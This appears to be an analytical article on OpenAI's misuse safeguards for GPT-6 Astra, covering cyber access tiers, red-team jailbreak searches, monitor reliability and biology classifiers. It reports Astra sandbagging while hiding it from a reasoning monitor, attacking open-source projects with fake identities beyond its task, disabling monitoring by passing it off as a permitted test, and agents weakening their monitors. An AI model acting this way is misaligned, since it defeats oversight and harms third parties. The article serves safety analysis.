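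Access level greatly affects what defenders can do with Astra. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. For authorized attack testing, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Daybreak Blue users could also complete every task in OpenAI's test of finding, analyzing and patching flaws. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a Critical rating doesn't mean every user can have the model attack hardened systems.

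Most of this restriction existed before Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's standard version completed only 5% of the proof-of-concept tasks. The image viewer's developer would therefore have had trouble getting an exploit from either model without joining the program, even to test their own software.

Daybreak Blue doesn't remove every limit. Even with this access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests. OpenAI also introduced the access in stages. Fortune reports that the first users included the US government and companies in the trusted access program, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to watch how these users used Astra before admitting more users. This follows the framework's trust-based claim, but the claim's strength depends on how well OpenAI vets people and how quickly it notices a stolen account.

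### Attacks on Astra's misuse safeguards

One advantage of testing safeguards in cybersecurity rather than biology is that OpenAI can safely check whether harmful help works. If a jailbreak leads the model to write an exploit, testers can run it in a closed environment instead of asking experts whether it would probably work.

OpenAI used this method on the model and its safeguards together. None of the cyber jailbreaks people had previously reported produced a successful exploit on the benchmark. OpenAI's automated attackers also tried systematic variations on known attacks, and these failed too. But searches for entirely new methods found jailbreaks that got the system to help with exploit development, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

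One part of the search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running a single GPU for almost 23 years, not counting the computing used by the attackers. OpenAI's attackers could see the model's reasoning and the private safeguard policies, which made their job easier than a real attacker's.

Four private red-teaming organizations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for success. This is encouraging, especially since the testers could see which layer had blocked them, but OpenAI's own search did find some such jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't report how long each organization searched, so readers can't estimate how much effort a new jailbreak would take.

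### When a model can affect its monitor

Some monitors depend on Astra's chain of thought, which has become less reliable evidence. In tests of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. OpenAI's tests of o3 had offered some reassurance because that model could not control its reasoning on request. An attacker has a better chance of getting Astra to leave out incriminating material just by asking.

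In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, though it had caught almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that also see a model's actions do better. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to sabotage its systems, a specialized monitor with the full record rarely missed a successful attempt. Hacking requires actions, so hiding the reasoning is less useful to an attacker.

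Training appears to have made Astra less likely to exceed its instructions. OpenAI placed a vulnerable service near some of the hardest ExploitGym problems to see whether models would attack it instead of solving the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol made substantial attacks in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra made none.

However, the UK AI Security Institute found that in simulated security challenges, Astra sometimes attacked open-source projects outside the assignment, for instance by creating fake identities and contributing malicious code. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, so its behavior on real systems could differ. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a zero on OpenAI's test as proof that training has solved the problem.

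In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the systems monitoring them. This is a serious problem for any calculation that treats training and monitoring as independent layers. If a model turns off its monitor when it fails, the monitor will miss the harm, however well it performed in tests.

ChatGPT's misuse monitors should be less exposed, because OpenAI runs them on its own servers, where a customer's agent normally can't reach them. The danger is greater inside OpenAI, where agents work on the company's code. In one sabotage test, OpenAI told Astra to run a model without monitoring in a reconstruction of the company's systems. Astra succeeded by presenting the change as a permitted test, and the specialized monitor could see the full record but didn't flag the change. OpenAI can make the layers more independent by denying agents permission to alter their own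 oversight, so that safety doesn't depend on agents leaving it alone.

### Biology since GPT-5

OpenAI's biology safeguards changed less, partly because the company lowered its estimate of how dangerous GPT-5 had been. On March 17, 2026, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had not reached High in biology. It based this mainly on the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those without it. OpenAI then rated the smaller GPT-5.4 mini below High because its biological abilities were close to GPT-5's.

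This was more confidence than the trial could support. The small sample left a wide range of plausible effects, including a real benefit, and participants had access to GPT-5 only for the later part of the study. OpenAI acknowledged both limitations but concluded that neither changed its judgment. The decision mattered for the division between training and monitoring because a model below High doesn't need the safeguards that the framework requires at that level. OpenAI still gave GPT-5.4 mini its full safety training.

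OpenAI continued to treat its more capable models as High. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it reused GPT-5's biology safeguards. By GPT-6.2 Astra, it had added activation classifiers to the first tier of the monitor. The reasoning monitor examines any conversation flagged by either these or the updated topical classifiers. The first tier is therefore less likely to miss misuse, since an attacker has to avoid both kinds of classifier. In offline tests, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5's.

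The larger measured change was in the model. These scores are for the models alone, without monitors.

| Biology prompts | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe requests answered safely | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use requests answered safely | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Harmless requests not refused | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

Astra gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of severe requests, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it refused harmless requests slightly more often. GPT-5 scored 0.921 on a different set of prompts, written by expert red-teamers, so the figures don't measure progress since 2025.

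Astra did less well in SecureBio's test with safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. SecureBio counted both blocked answers and answers without real substance as refusals. OpenAI's high scores measure compliance with its own policy, which may not match SecureBio's view of what should be refused, so some of the 17.1% of requests that the system didn't refuse may have been low-risk.

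OpenAI also trained Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and account enforcement to "decorrelate" them, so that the layers would be less likely to fail together. This is a useful response to the risk that one disguise fools every layer, though the layers still depend on OpenAI's judgment of which content is dangerous. OpenAI has not published the monitor's recall on answers that had already gotten past Astra's training, which would be the most direct test of whether the approach worked.

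The rest of the biology defense follows the 2025 approach, including trusted access for vetted research organizations and the bounty program, which has been permanent since July. OpenAI accepts that one bad answer may get past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, detailed troubleshooting. For general users, it says, "we rely on refusals, blocks, and bans".

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, the version OpenAI released in November, shows why OpenAI still needs classifier blocks. Weeks after OpenAI published Astra's near-perfect score on severe biology prompts, SecureBio found that an early variant rarely refused screening-evasion requests without its classifiers. Until OpenAI corrected the model, the classifiers provided nearly all the protection against these requests, which OpenAI's policy prohibits for everyone.
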